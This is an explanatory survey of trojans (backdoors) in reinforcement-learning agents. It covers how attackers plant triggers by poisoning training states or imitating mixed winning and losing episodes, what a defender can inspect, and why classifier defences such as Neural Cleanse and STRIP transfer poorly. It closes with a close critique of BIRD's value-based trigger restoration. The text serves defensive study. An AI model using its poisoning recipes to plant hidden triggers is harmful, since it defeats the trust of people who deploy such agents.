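# Detecting and removing trojans in sequential decision-making agents

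## What a trojaned policy is and what a defender can inspect

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine learning model. It stays dormant until the trigger, a signal the attacker chose, appears in the model's input. Research on trojans began with image classifiers, where a small visual mark could make a network misread a stop sign. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) extended the attack to agents that act over many steps. Its Atari agents played normally until a patch of pixels appeared in the corner of the screen, and then played badly.

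These agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial, error and reward. Training takes so much computing that many users rely on agents trained by larger organisations, as Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) note in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. Those users have to decide whether to trust a network whose training they did not observe.

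### An agent on a grid

In a simple example, an agent starts in the top left corner of a small grid and has to reach a goal square in the bottom right. A line of lava with a single gap crosses the grid, and stepping into lava ends the episode. The reward rule comes from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US government programme TrojAI, which used such grids among its test environments. An agent that reaches the goal after t steps, out of at most T, earns 1 − 0.9t/T, and an agent that steps into lava or runs out of steps earns 0. With T = 100, reaching the goal in 20 steps earns 0.82, and reaching it in 60 steps earns 0.46.

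This is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the agent and the lava are), a set of actions (turn, step forward), probabilities for moving from one state to the next given an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On this grid, the agent's observation is only part of the state, the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. A policy π maps the observation to an action, or to a probability for each action. From here on, every policy is a neural network.

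The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

With γ = 0.99, the 20-step walk has a return of about 0.67. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and many training methods also learn a value function. Q(s, a) estimates the return from state s if the agent takes action a there, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each one. Suppose an agent beside the gap steps through it with probability 0.9, for a Q of 0.8, and into the lava with probability 0.1, for a Q of 0. Then V is 0.72. Q is 0.08 above V for stepping through the gap and 0.72 below V for stepping into the lava, so the training method shifts probability from the lava to the gap. Kiourti and colleagues call the difference Q − V the advantage. Their training method uses one network for the policy and another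 for V. Running the agent requires only the policy network, so a buyer may never receive the value network.

### A policy with two behaviours

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, define a trojaned policy piece by piece:

$$\pi_{T}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{before any trigger} \\ \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{once triggered} \end{cases}$$

On the grid, the winning policy walks to the goal and the failing one walks into the lava. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) first used the formula for two-player games, which is where the names come from. The formula describes the agent's behaviour, not its code. Anyone reading a program with a visible "if triggered" branch would notice the trojan, so the attacker trains a single network to reproduce both behaviours, which puts the switch somewhere in the weights.

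*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) divides the states into a normal set and a triggered set, which makes the trojaned policy an ordinary function of the current state. This is sound provided the state includes whatever the agent remembers. In the BackdooRL attack, the trigger is brief and the victim must keep failing after it ends, so Wang and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. A single observation from the middle of such an episode is not enough to tell which half of the formula applies.

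Kiourti and colleagues state the attacker's aims in terms of return. Let J(π, E) be the expected return of policy π in environment E, let π* be a normally trained policy and π̃ the trojaned one, and let Ẽ be the environment with the trigger present. There are three conditions:

$$|J(\pi^*, E) - J(\tilde{\pi}, E)| < \varepsilon_1$$

$$J(\pi^*, E) - J(\tilde{\pi}, \tilde{E}) \ \text{ as large as possible}$$

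$$|J(\pi^*, E) - J(\pi^*, \tilde{E})| < \varepsilon_2$$

A trojaned policy performs about as well as a normal one without the trigger and far worse with it. The trigger hardly affects a normal policy.

The second condition equates harm with lost return, but not every definition does. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the triggered policy shift toward a target behaviour chosen by the attacker. An agent that still reaches the goal, but by a route the attacker chose, would be trojaned under this definition and could pass as clean under the other. The choice of definition matters because many defences look for a fall in return.

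The third condition separates a trojan from an adversarial example, which is a small change to the input that makes an honestly trained network err. Someone finds an adversarial example by searching after training, whereas an attacker chooses a trojan's trigger first and trains the network to respond to it. The two are hard to distinguish in practice. Reese and colleagues observe that they look much the same from outside, and that researchers have even used adversarial perturbations as triggers. To test the third condition directly, a defender would also need a normally trained policy for comparison, which a buyer seldom has.

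Ordinary mistakes also make trojans harder to identify. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, trained a trojaned agent on a lava grid that reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger. It failed in the other three through ordinary mistakes. A defender who sees an agent walk into lava does not know whether a trojan or an ordinary mistake caused it, and a badly trained clean agent walks into lava often. According to Reese and colleagues, detectors often mistook simple errors for trojans, and these false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI.

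Agents can also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. In the video game CoinRun, the agent has to collect a coin, which always lies at the far right in the standard levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to run to the right and, when the coin was elsewhere, went past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and adds a remedy. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. Like a trojaned agent, an agent that has learned such a shortcut competently does the wrong thing under some condition, but no one chose that condition or kept it secret. Reese and colleagues call accidental shortcuts "natural trojans" and warn that attackers might exploit them as well. A detector that judges only behaviour has no basis for excluding them. A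 buyer might well find a warning from the detector useful, but it would not show that the seller was malicious.

### Three kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is an observation trigger, a pattern added to what the agent sees. Kiourti and colleagues used a three-by-three patch of pixels in the upper left corner of an Atari frame. Ashcraft and Karra trained agents on the game Boxing with the corner greyed out as the trigger, and the average score fell from 52 without it to −60 with it. In the definition in *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which concerns programs that control mobile phone networks, the agent receives the true state plus a perturbation, while the environment continues from the true state. On the grid, the lava stays where it was and only the agent's observation of it changes. The attacker needs a way to alter that observation, but Reese and colleagues think an adversary in the field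 would probably have no access to the signal between a sensor and the network.

An attacker who uses an in-distribution trigger does not need such access. Ashcraft and Karra call a pattern an in-distribution trigger if it belongs to Ω, the set of all observations that the environment can produce, and a simple trigger if it does not. Their example of an in-distribution trigger is a cross or T of lava squares, which the grid can form by itself. When their agent saw the cross, it walked into it in 94 of 100 episodes.

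Vyas and colleagues use the term more loosely, for triggers that blend into the expected data but are exceedingly rare in natural play. One example is a single missing tile in the wall of the game Breakout, which looks plausible although the game's mechanics would not produce it in practice. On the stricter definition, that pattern seems to fall outside Ω. Which definition matters depends on the defender. A filter that compares frames with typical frames may well pass the tile, while a defender who knows the rules of the game could in principle rule it out, but neither approach catches the lava cross.

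A behavioural trigger consists of another agent's actions. In BackdooRL, the standard case, two simulated robots race, wrestle or block each other, and one is trojaned to lose when the other performs the trigger, which was standing still in all four games. Across these games, the victim's winning rate fell by between 17% and 37% after the trigger appeared. Its losing rate rose by less, between 4% and 33%, because some of the lost wins became ties. This trojan is far less reliable than the lava cross, and a defender who played one triggered match could easily see the victim win.

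These kinds of trigger overlap. The BackdooRL trigger also lies within the normal range of observations, because standing still is a legal move. Yu and colleagues instead sort triggers by duration, into instant ones and sequential ones that unfold over several steps. Duration determines the size of the defender's search. Finding a patch means searching over its position and colour, while finding a sequence of movements by a jointed robot means searching over an unknown length and a continuous choice at every step.

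### How a trojan gets in

Most of the trojaned agents in this literature are made in one of two ways. In TrojDRL, the attacker adds the trigger to a small part of the training experience and alters the reward, so that the harmful action appears best whenever the trigger is present. Tampering with as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough. The attacker may be the company that does the training, or may only control the environment in which the victim's owner trains. BackdooRL instead trains the network to imitate a mixture of recorded episodes, which show expert, winning play when the trigger is absent and quick failure when it is present. The method affects what traces remain. Altered rewards also shape the value function, so its estimates for triggered states reflect the attacker's rewards, while imitation uses no reward and need not leave a value function behind.

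### What the defender holds

The typical defender is the buyer of a pretrained policy, but studies differ widely in what they assume the buyer has access to.

Defenses differ in what they assume the defender can access. Vyas and colleagues assume an end user, such as the owner of a self-driving car, who has the policy's architecture and weights and the original environment but lacks the resources to retrain anything. In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues also give the defender the value network and enough computing power to fine-tune the policy, though not to train one from scratch. Guo and colleagues assume a defender who can run the agent in its environment and record observations and rewards, but has no access to the training or the value network. They count the missing value network among the main difficulties of this setting.

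Vyas and colleagues and *BIRD* also both assume a clean environment, one that the defender knows to contain no trigger. This is easy to arrange when the trigger is a pixel patch, because the patch is absent unless someone adds it. It is less clear what the assumption means for an in-distribution trigger. A grid that places its lava at random will sometimes produce a cross, and a defender who does not know that the cross is the trigger cannot exclude it.

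In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues assume the defender has neither the policy's weights nor clean data. This defender might be a customer who can only query the agent, in an environment that may already be poisoned. The customer can, however, use a simulator to test candidate sequences of events and see how the agent responds. The defender in *ORAN-DEFEND* also cannot inspect or retrain the policy, but has a sample of clean states (2,048 by default).

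A method's stated assumptions do not always match what it uses. Yu and colleagues describe a defender who can only download or outsource the finished policy, but their detector compares the policy's action probabilities with means and standard deviations from clean runs. The defender therefore needs either a clean environment or a log of clean behaviour.

A reference set is a collection of policies already labelled clean or trojaned, from which a detector can learn to tell the two apart. Research programmes can make one by training hundreds of agents, and a large purchaser or certification body might do the same, but a person who has downloaded a single policy cannot.

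Owners who train their own agents can also be victims. In the weaker of the two attacks that Kiourti and colleagues consider, the owner trains the agent in an environment that the attacker has built or altered. This owner has the weights, the value network and a full record of training, but may not have a clean environment.

### Four tasks

"Defence" covers four jobs, and a method may do one of them well without touching the rest.

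Judging a policy means deciding whether it is trojaned before anyone relies on it. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this using discrepancies in how a policy evaluates its observations, without having to find the trigger.

Restoring the trigger means finding a pattern or a sequence of actions that sets the trojan off, even if it isn't the one the attacker planted. *Plan2Cleanse* counts any sequence of opponent actions that brings the agent a low return as a valid trigger. This definition is practical because the defender has no original trigger to compare with, but it also includes sequences that beat the agent through an ordinary weakness rather than a trojan. *BIRD* restores a trigger first, then judges the result by checking how much return the agent loses when that trigger is present.

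A defender has to recognise a triggered episode while the agent is running, and doing so is useful only if it happens before the damage. Vyas and colleagues envisage an alarm that hands control of a car back to a human driver. Other methods clean the observation or substitute a safer action.

Repair means changing the policy's weights to stop the trigger from working while preserving normal performance. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues first identify the trigger by explaining the policy's decisions, then retrain the policy against it. Reese and colleagues point out that repairing a model without first judging whether it has a trojan reduces its normal performance somewhat, even if the model was clean.

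The access a method needs depends on whether it is detecting a trojan or removing one. *Plan2Cleanse* lists PolicyCleanse among the methods that require the policy's parameters, while Guo and colleagues, who developed PolicyCleanse, say it does not. Both can be right because PolicyCleanse only has to run the agent to search for a trigger, but needs the parameters to retrain it.

### Measures

A detector usually gives each policy or episode a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Recall is the share of trojaned cases that it catches. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the F1 score combines precision P with recall R:

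$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 depends on the share of test episodes that are triggered. Vyas and colleagues report detecting up to 92% of triggered episodes with 3% false alarms, and F1 scores of up to 0.94. If half of the episodes are triggered, those two rates give an F1 of 0.94. If only one episode in a hundred is triggered, which is probably still more often than real triggers occur, the same detector raises about 30 false alarms for every 9 correct ones, and F1 drops to about 0.38.

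The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the choice of threshold or on the ratio of trojaned to clean cases. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. However, a defender judging a single policy still has to choose a threshold, and a high AUC does not indicate which one to use.

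Cross-entropy applies to detectors that report a probability p of a trojan. With y = 1 for a trojaned case and y = 0 for a clean one, the penalty is

$$-\,[\,y \ln p + (1 - y)\ln(1 - p)\,]$$

averaged over all cases. Always answering 0.5 costs 0.69. Giving a clean policy a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, giving it 0.999 costs 6.9, and complete certainty in the wrong answer costs infinitely much. TrojAI began with this measure. Its teams learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and spent considerable time on calibration, until the organisers made AUC the main measure.

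For repair, and for any defence that intervenes while the agent runs, the basic measures are the return with and without the trigger, each taken before and after the defence. Both are necessary because a lava agent that has learned to stand still will avoid walking into a cross but will also fail to reach the goal. Even if both returns are good, the agent may still be trojaned, since Yu and colleagues cite attacks under which rewards look normal while the trojan is active.

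## Why defences for image classifiers do not carry over to policies

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A policy for an Atari game has similar inputs and outputs, since it receives a frame and picks one of a handful of actions. Researchers already had several defences for trojaned classifiers, so an obvious first step was to treat each action as a class and run those defences on policies.

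### How the classifier defences work

A trigger gives a classifier a shortcut. A small patch turns any image into the attacker's target class, whereas turning every image into some other class usually means repainting much more of it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), turn this into a test. For each class y, they search for a mask m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 (unchanged) and 1 (replaced), and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colours:

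$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here f is the classifier, X is a set of clean images, and ℓ is a penalty for any answer other than y. The last term adds up the values in the mask, so it penalises larger masks. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that the resulting trigger makes f classify more than 99% of the images as y.

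The search yields one mask size per class, and an outlier test looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. Suppose ten classes need masks of 15, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 14.8. The smallest mask is 82.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 82.5/14.8, or about 5.6. Any small mask with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a trojan. In the original experiments, all six trojaned classifiers scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2.

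The test has weaknesses even on classifiers. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search can get stuck and miss the kind of patch it was designed for, and an attacker can evade the size threshold with a large, faint trigger such as a reflection. On one collection of photographs, the restored "trigger" for the class airplane looked like an airplane. Researchers still use the test, for example to check a new attack in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026). Pixel, a later method, also restores triggers and judges them by size.

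STRIP checks incoming images while the classifier is in use. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each image with up to 100 clean ones and examine the predictions. If someone blends a handwritten 8 with a 3, a 5 and a 0, the classifier gives varying answers. If the 8 carries a trigger, the answer is the target class every time. The score is the entropy of the predictions, averaged over N blends:

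$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

where y with subscripts n and i is the probability of class i for blend n. A low H raises the alarm. Strictly, H measures how unsure the classifier is about each blend, rather than how much the answers differ between blends. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in a test on photographs, and none in a test on traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits that carried a small square. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger that works only on some classes of image can evade the method.

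Some triggers are not patches at all. An attacker can use a change in the style of the whole image, which a small mask cannot reproduce. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, look inside the network instead. Their method, FeatureRE, assumes that triggered images share the values of certain internal activations:

$$H^{*} = \{a \mid m\odot a = m\odot t\}$$

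In this formula, a is the full set of activations at one layer, m selects some of them, and t gives the values they take. For every class, the method searches jointly for an image transformation and for an m and t that the transformed images match. It also needs a small set of clean images.

### Where policies break the premises

All of these methods look for one class that the trigger forces, but a trojaned policy may not have a fixed target. In TrojDRL, the attacker can either choose a target action or train the agent to act at random whenever the trigger appears. If the agent acts at random, no action is unusually easy to reach, and the policy should not show the unusual certainty that STRIP detects. A simulated humanoid that moves by setting 17 continuous values at each step also has no list of actions to check one by one.

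Even when there is a target action, a small mask that produces it is weak evidence of a trojan. The ball in Pong is a few pixels, and a clean policy ought to move its paddle when those pixels move. A mask that paints in a ball would be equivalent to the restored airplane. Pong also has only six actions, so the outlier test compares just six mask sizes.

Defences for image classifiers also assume that one input leads to one decision. They alter an image and check the classifier's output. But a behavioural trigger spreads over many observations, and a policy with memory may not react to any of them alone, so a mask over a single frame cannot describe the trigger. The defender also cannot edit an opponent's movements directly, because they have to result from actions the opponent takes in the simulator. Most simulators provide no gradient to guide the search for those actions.

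Anyone with the correct labels can immediately see a classifier's mistakes, but a policy's actions have no such labels, and the harm may come much later. On the lava grid, turning left at step 12 might do no harm, or it might lead the agent away from the gap until it runs out of steps at step 100. Working out which step caused a later loss is the problem of temporal credit. When Guo and colleagues compared the accumulated rewards of triggered and untriggered robots, they found it safer to wait 40 steps or more before judging. Their detector therefore stops acting and observes the robot for another 50 steps. By then the robot has taken dozens of actions, any of which could have caused the loss.

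The classifier defences also need held-out clean data. For images, this only requires setting some pictures aside, but a policy's data come from running it, so clean data require a clean environment. Yuan and colleagues point out that for a self-driving car, this means simulating roads and traffic, which buyers often cannot afford. An outside company could build the simulator, but once it is released, attackers may be able to use it too.

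### Trigger sparsity in numbers

Trigger sparsity is the rarity of the trigger, either among the inputs a defender could try or among the episodes the agent goes through.

A 3×3-pixel patch can occupy 82 × 82 = 6,724 positions in an 84×84-pixel frame. A defender who knew the patch's colours could try every position. Unknown colours add far more candidates, but gradient descent on the mask and pattern avoids testing them one by one.

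In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a behavioural trigger lasts 25 steps by default. A humanoid opponent sets 17 numbers at each step, so the trigger consists of 425 numbers. Even if each number could take only three levels (low, middle and high), there would be 3^425 possible sequences, or about 6 × 10^202, which is too many for any computer to try.

A defender might instead watch the agent and wait for the trigger to appear. In the *BIRD* study by Chen and colleagues, trojaned Breakout agents had an average return of 298 without the trigger and 8 with the trigger in every frame. Suppose one episode in 200 falls from 298 to 8. The mean return then falls by 290/200 = 1.45. For this fall to be twice the standard error of the mean, the defender needs

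$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{1.45}\right)^2$$

episodes, where σ is the standard deviation of the return. The study reports a spread of 37 between its five policies. Single episodes probably vary more, but taking 37 for ordinary episodes and adding the rare collapses gives a σ of about 42. The answer is about 3,400 episodes, of which about 17 are triggered. This assumes that the defender already knows the clean mean. If not, the comparison takes about 6,000 episodes from the suspect environment and another 6,000 from a clean one.

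After 598 episodes, a defender has a 95% chance of having seen at least one triggered episode, but cannot identify it by its disastrous outcome alone because the agent also fails for ordinary reasons. The lava agent did so in 3 of 100 episodes. At that rate, 598 episodes would contain about 18 ordinary failures and 3 triggered ones. Counting failures does not help much either, because the trojan raises the failure rate only from 3% to about 3.5%, and it would take about 5,700 episodes for that rise to reach two standard errors. To tell the failures apart, the defender has to find the step at which each episode went wrong, which is again the problem of temporal credit.

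These figures also assume that the trigger appears during testing. If the attacker withholds it until the agent is deployed, observing the agent in tests will not reveal the trojan, however long the tests run.

### Results on policies

Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and Pixel on policies for four Atari games and on two sets of policies for a team combat game called SMAC. Each of the six tests had five trojaned and five clean policies, and both methods had low F1 scores in all of them. The defender had a clean environment, so a lack of clean data cannot explain the low scores. But the Atari trojans in these tests made the agent act at random, so neither method had a fixed target to find.

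To test whether size is a good way to judge a restored trigger, the same study judged the triggers that BIRD had restored either by size or by how much return the agent lost. On the Atari game Qbert, size gave an F1 of 0.57 and lost return gave 0.91. On one of the SMAC tests, the scores were 0.35 and 1.00. Chen and colleagues write that they carefully tuned the size threshold and report the best result. That is hard to reconcile with these scores, because when half of the policies are trojaned, a threshold loose enough to flag all of them gives an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than both size scores. Lost return may well be the better measure, but the gap is probably smaller than reported.

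Yuan and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and STRIP against trojans with a fixed target action. They scored each restored trigger for fidelity (its similarity to the planted trigger) and then retrained the policy against it. The returns below come from games in which the trigger appears some of the time.

| Defence | Fidelity, Pong | Return, Pong | Fidelity, Space Invaders | Return, Space Invaders |
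|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.01 | – | 108 |
| Retraining without a restored trigger | – | 0.03 | – | 639 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.22 | 294 |
| FeatureRE | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 403 |
| STRIP | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 682 |

Neural Cleanse had a fidelity of 0.30 on Breakout, the third Atari game, and only 0.05 on SMAC. The published formulas for precision and recall divide the difference between the two triggers by the size of one of them, so a perfect match would score 0. But Yuan and colleagues treat high scores as good, so they presumably calculated overlap instead. STRIP flags inputs and does not produce a trigger, so its fidelity must also depend on some extra step that extracts one.

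Fidelity is a poor predictor of how well the retrained policy performs. FeatureRE had higher fidelity than STRIP on Pong, but the policy retrained with STRIP did far better. In Space Invaders, retraining without any restored trigger beat both Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE.

STRIP's results suggest that some classifier defences carry over when their assumptions hold. The trigger in these tests was a patch that forces the same action in any frame, the kind of trigger STRIP was built for. Neural Cleanse failed even with a fixed target action. One possible reason is that some of the frames it used may have contained the trigger, since Yuan and colleagues assume no access to a clean environment.

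A second team, Chen and colleagues, got similar results for Neural Cleanse in *Plan2Cleanse*. The defence made a trojaned Breakout agent worse, reducing its return from 16.3 to 6.5 with the trigger and from 22.9 to 8.2 without it. The team could not reproduce the performance reported for SHINE, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author, so its agreement on Neural Cleanse carries some weight. Still, all these comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival defence.

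### What makes policies easier to test

The defender of a policy can use reward, a signal that a classifier does not provide. Given a candidate trigger, the defender can check how much it lowers the agent's return, as BIRD does. With the true patch, the Breakout return falls from 298 to 8, a drop of almost eight times the standard deviation assumed above. One episode would be fairly convincing, whereas a defender who only watches the agent would need thousands. With Neural Cleanse, the defender has to infer from a trigger's size whether someone planted it, but the drop in return measures the harm directly. This check helps only against trojans that reduce the return.

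The figure of 3^425 also makes the search look harder than it is, because it treats the planted sequence as the only one that works. A network trained to recognise a trigger may not learn its exact form. On one face recognition model, Wang and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to recover a trigger less than a tenth the size of the planted one and in a different part of the image, and it still set off the trojan.

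Trojaned policies can also be set off by behaviour that differs from the trigger used in training. Guo and colleagues report that four-legged "ant" robots reacted most strongly to a trigger of 40 steps, although the attacker had trained them with one of 25. In a sumo game, trojaned humanoids were so sensitive to unfamiliar movements that even an untrained opponent could set them off.

The *Plan2Cleanse* experiments give a rough idea of how common working triggers are. Chen and colleagues had an opponent act at random for up to 1,000 episodes per attempt. It found a working trigger in 59% of attempts against ants and 3% against humanoids. If the episodes are independent, about one random episode in 1,100 contains a working trigger for an ant, and one in 33,000 for a humanoid. An ant sets eight numbers per step, so the calculation used for the humanoid gives about 10^95 sequences of 25 steps.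 If only one of them worked, random search would almost never find it. The ant figure may include some episodes that passed the test by chance, because the test accepted any episode in which the ant's return was unusually low, whereas a humanoid had to fall over.

A search that succeeds once in 33,000 episodes still takes a lot of compute. Reward can guide the search only if a nearly correct sequence lowers the agent's return. If the trojan stays dormant until the trigger is complete, a nearly correct sequence has the same effect on the return as one that is nowhere close.

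## Restoring a trigger from the agent's value estimates

The agent's value function can also guide the search for a trigger. BIRD, which Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, builds on the fact that altered rewards also distort the value function. If an attacker gives a very high reward for the harmful action while the trigger is present, the value function should predict a high return whenever the trigger appears. In the real environment, the agent never receives that reward, and the harmful action ruins its score.

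BIRD searches for the perturbation of the observations that most raises the agent's value estimate. It then adds that perturbation in a clean environment and measures the agent's actual return. If the policy is trojaned, the perturbation should resemble the trigger and the return should fall sharply. If the policy is clean, the return should not fall. Chen and colleagues expect the perturbation in that case either to guide the agent to better actions or to have little effect because the agent already plays well or the environment is too complicated.

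### How the search works

Let Δ be a perturbation with one number for each pixel of the observation s, and let ρ(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in s. In its simplest form, the search solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \sum_{s}\rho(s)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s+\Delta)\,Q(s+\Delta,a)$$

The inner sum is V(s + Δ), the value estimate for the altered observation. The method therefore searches for the single Δ that gives the highest average estimate.

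Without restrictions, it tends to return noise for clean and trojaned policies alike. Chen and colleagues add two penalties that describe what a trigger usually looks like:

$$R_1(\Delta)=\sum_{i,j}|\Delta_{i,j}|$$

$$R_2(\Delta)=\sum_{i,j}(\Delta_{i+1,j}-\Delta_{i,j})^2+\sum_{i,j}(\Delta_{i,j+1}-\Delta_{i,j})^2$$

R₁ favours small perturbations, since attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice. R₂ compares each pixel with its neighbours and favours solid patches, which are easier to apply in the physical world than scattered dots. For a 3×3 patch in the corner of the frame that raises every pixel by 1, R₁ is 9 and R₂ is 6, because only six edges separate the patch from unchanged pixels. If the nine changed pixels are scattered across the frame instead, R₁ is still 9 but R₂ is 36.

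BIRD does not set the pixel values directly. It draws them from Beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1 and have two shape parameters, α and β. Chen and colleagues expect this to give less noisy results than solving for each pixel value. If p is the number drawn for a pixel, then Δ = 2p − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the full range by which a pixel scaled from 0 to 1 can change. BIRD fixes α for all pixels and sets β = α + e, which leaves one unknown per pixel instead of two. The final perturbation uses the mean of the distribution:

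$$\Delta = 2\cdot\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+e}-1=\frac{-e}{2\alpha+e}$$

With α = 1, a pixel stays the same when e = 0, darkens by 0.5 when e = 2, and brightens by about 0.33 when e = −0.5.

An attacker might also move the trigger around or change its shape from one frame to the next. To allow for this, the full version of BIRD replaces e with the output of a function f of the observation, with parameters θ. If the trigger is fixed, f can simply learn to give the same output everywhere. The objective becomes

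$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_s}\big[V(s+\Delta_s)-\lambda_1R_1(\Delta_s)-\lambda_2R_2(\Delta_s)\big]$$

$$\Delta_s=2p_s-1,\qquad p_s\sim\text{Beta}\big(\alpha,\ \alpha+f_\theta(s)\big)$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the penalties. The published formula has plus signs in front of the penalties. Taken literally with positive weights, it would favour large, rough perturbations, so this is presumably a slip in the notation.

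BIRD solves the problem with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. It draws perturbations at random, computes the bracketed score G for each, and moves θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G\,\nabla_\theta \log \text{Beta}(p_s;\theta)\big]$$

so that high-scoring perturbations become more likely. The value network only has to return a number. Differentiating through it would be a more direct way to find out how each pixel affects the estimate, but it is also the standard recipe for an adversarial example. Chen and colleagues avoid those gradients because the search might settle on a pattern that fools the value network without changing what the agent does.

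That precaution probably makes such patterns harder to find, but they would still score well, because a high estimate raises G whatever causes it. If the defender has a network for V rather than Q, G does not even depend on which action the policy takes in response to the altered observation. If the search settled on such a pattern for a trojaned policy, the return would stay level and BIRD would miss the trojan.

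The search is fairly fast. In their single-agent tests, Yu and colleagues measured 12 minutes for BIRD's trigger restoration, against 4.8 hours for SHINE's. The search also appears to need only the outputs of the two networks. The repair stage, which resets neurons and retrains the network, does need the policy's parameters, as PolicyCleanse's repair stage does.

### From a restored trigger to a verdict

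To judge the policy, BIRD runs it for a number of games without the restored perturbation, then for the same number with the perturbation added to every observation. The score is

$$\phi=\frac{\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta)-\bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}}$$

where the two terms on top are the average returns with and without the perturbation, and η_max is the largest difference in return that the environment allows. BIRD flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. Chen and colleagues chose this strict threshold to avoid false alarms, because their defender has no set of clean policies on which to calibrate one.

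Suppose η_max is 300 in Breakout. If the policy's return falls from 298 to 8, φ = −290/300, or about −0.97, and BIRD flags the policy. If the return falls only to 60, φ is about −0.79 and the policy passes, although it has lost four fifths of its return. BIRD would flag it only if the return fell to 28 or below.

The verdict also depends on η_max. With a maximum of 400, even the fall to 8 would score only −0.73. The test would miss this trojan at any η_max above 322, so η_max has to be close to what a good policy earns rather than the highest score the game allows.

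### Detection results

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in nine scenarios. Six were the Atari and SMAC tests on which Neural Cleanse and Pixel scored poorly, and the other three were BackdooRL games between simulated robots, to which neither method applies. Each scenario again had five trojaned and five clean policies, all well trained. BIRD's F1 scores were 1.00 on Space Invaders and on the SMAC team trained with the COMA algorithm, 0.909 on Qbert, and 0.667 on You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one robot tries to block another.

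With so few policies, it is possible to work out what these scores mean. If BIRD correctly flags t of the five trojaned policies and wrongly flags f of the five clean ones, then

$$F_1=\frac{2t}{t+f+5}$$

BIRD can score 0.909 only by catching all five trojans and flagging one clean policy. On You-Shall-Not-Pass, its 0.667 could come from catching three trojans with one false alarm, four with three false alarms, or all five with five false alarms, in which case it would have flagged every policy it was given.

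The false alarm on Qbert is a problem for the argument behind BIRD, because it means that a clean policy lost at least 0.9 of the maximum return under a perturbation that should have helped it or done nothing. The lava grid shows how this can happen. If the defender paints a goal square directly in front of the agent, a clean value network will predict immediate success. The agent then steps forward, and if the real square contains lava, the episode ends. The perturbation raises the value estimate by making the agent's situation look better without changing it. BIRD's objective does not rule out such a perturbation, which is both small and dense.

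Further tests suggest that the verdict on a clean policy can change between runs. Chen and colleagues varied the Space Invaders trojan and compared each new set of five trojaned policies with the same five clean ones. The poisoning rate is the share of training states where the attacker adds the trigger. The last two columns follow from the formula above.

| Trojan in Space Invaders | F1 | Trojans missed | False alarms |
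|---|---|---|---|
| Default: 3×3 square, poisoning rate 0.1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 0.909 | 0 | 1 |
| Triangle | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5×5 square | 0.833 | 0 | 2 |
| 7×7 square | 0.889 | 1 | 0 |
| Poisoning rate 0.2 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoning rate 0.4 | 0.889 | 1 | 0 |

The shape of the trojan cannot affect a clean policy, so the false alarms probably come from randomness in the search. Someone judging a single policy would benefit from running BIRD several times.

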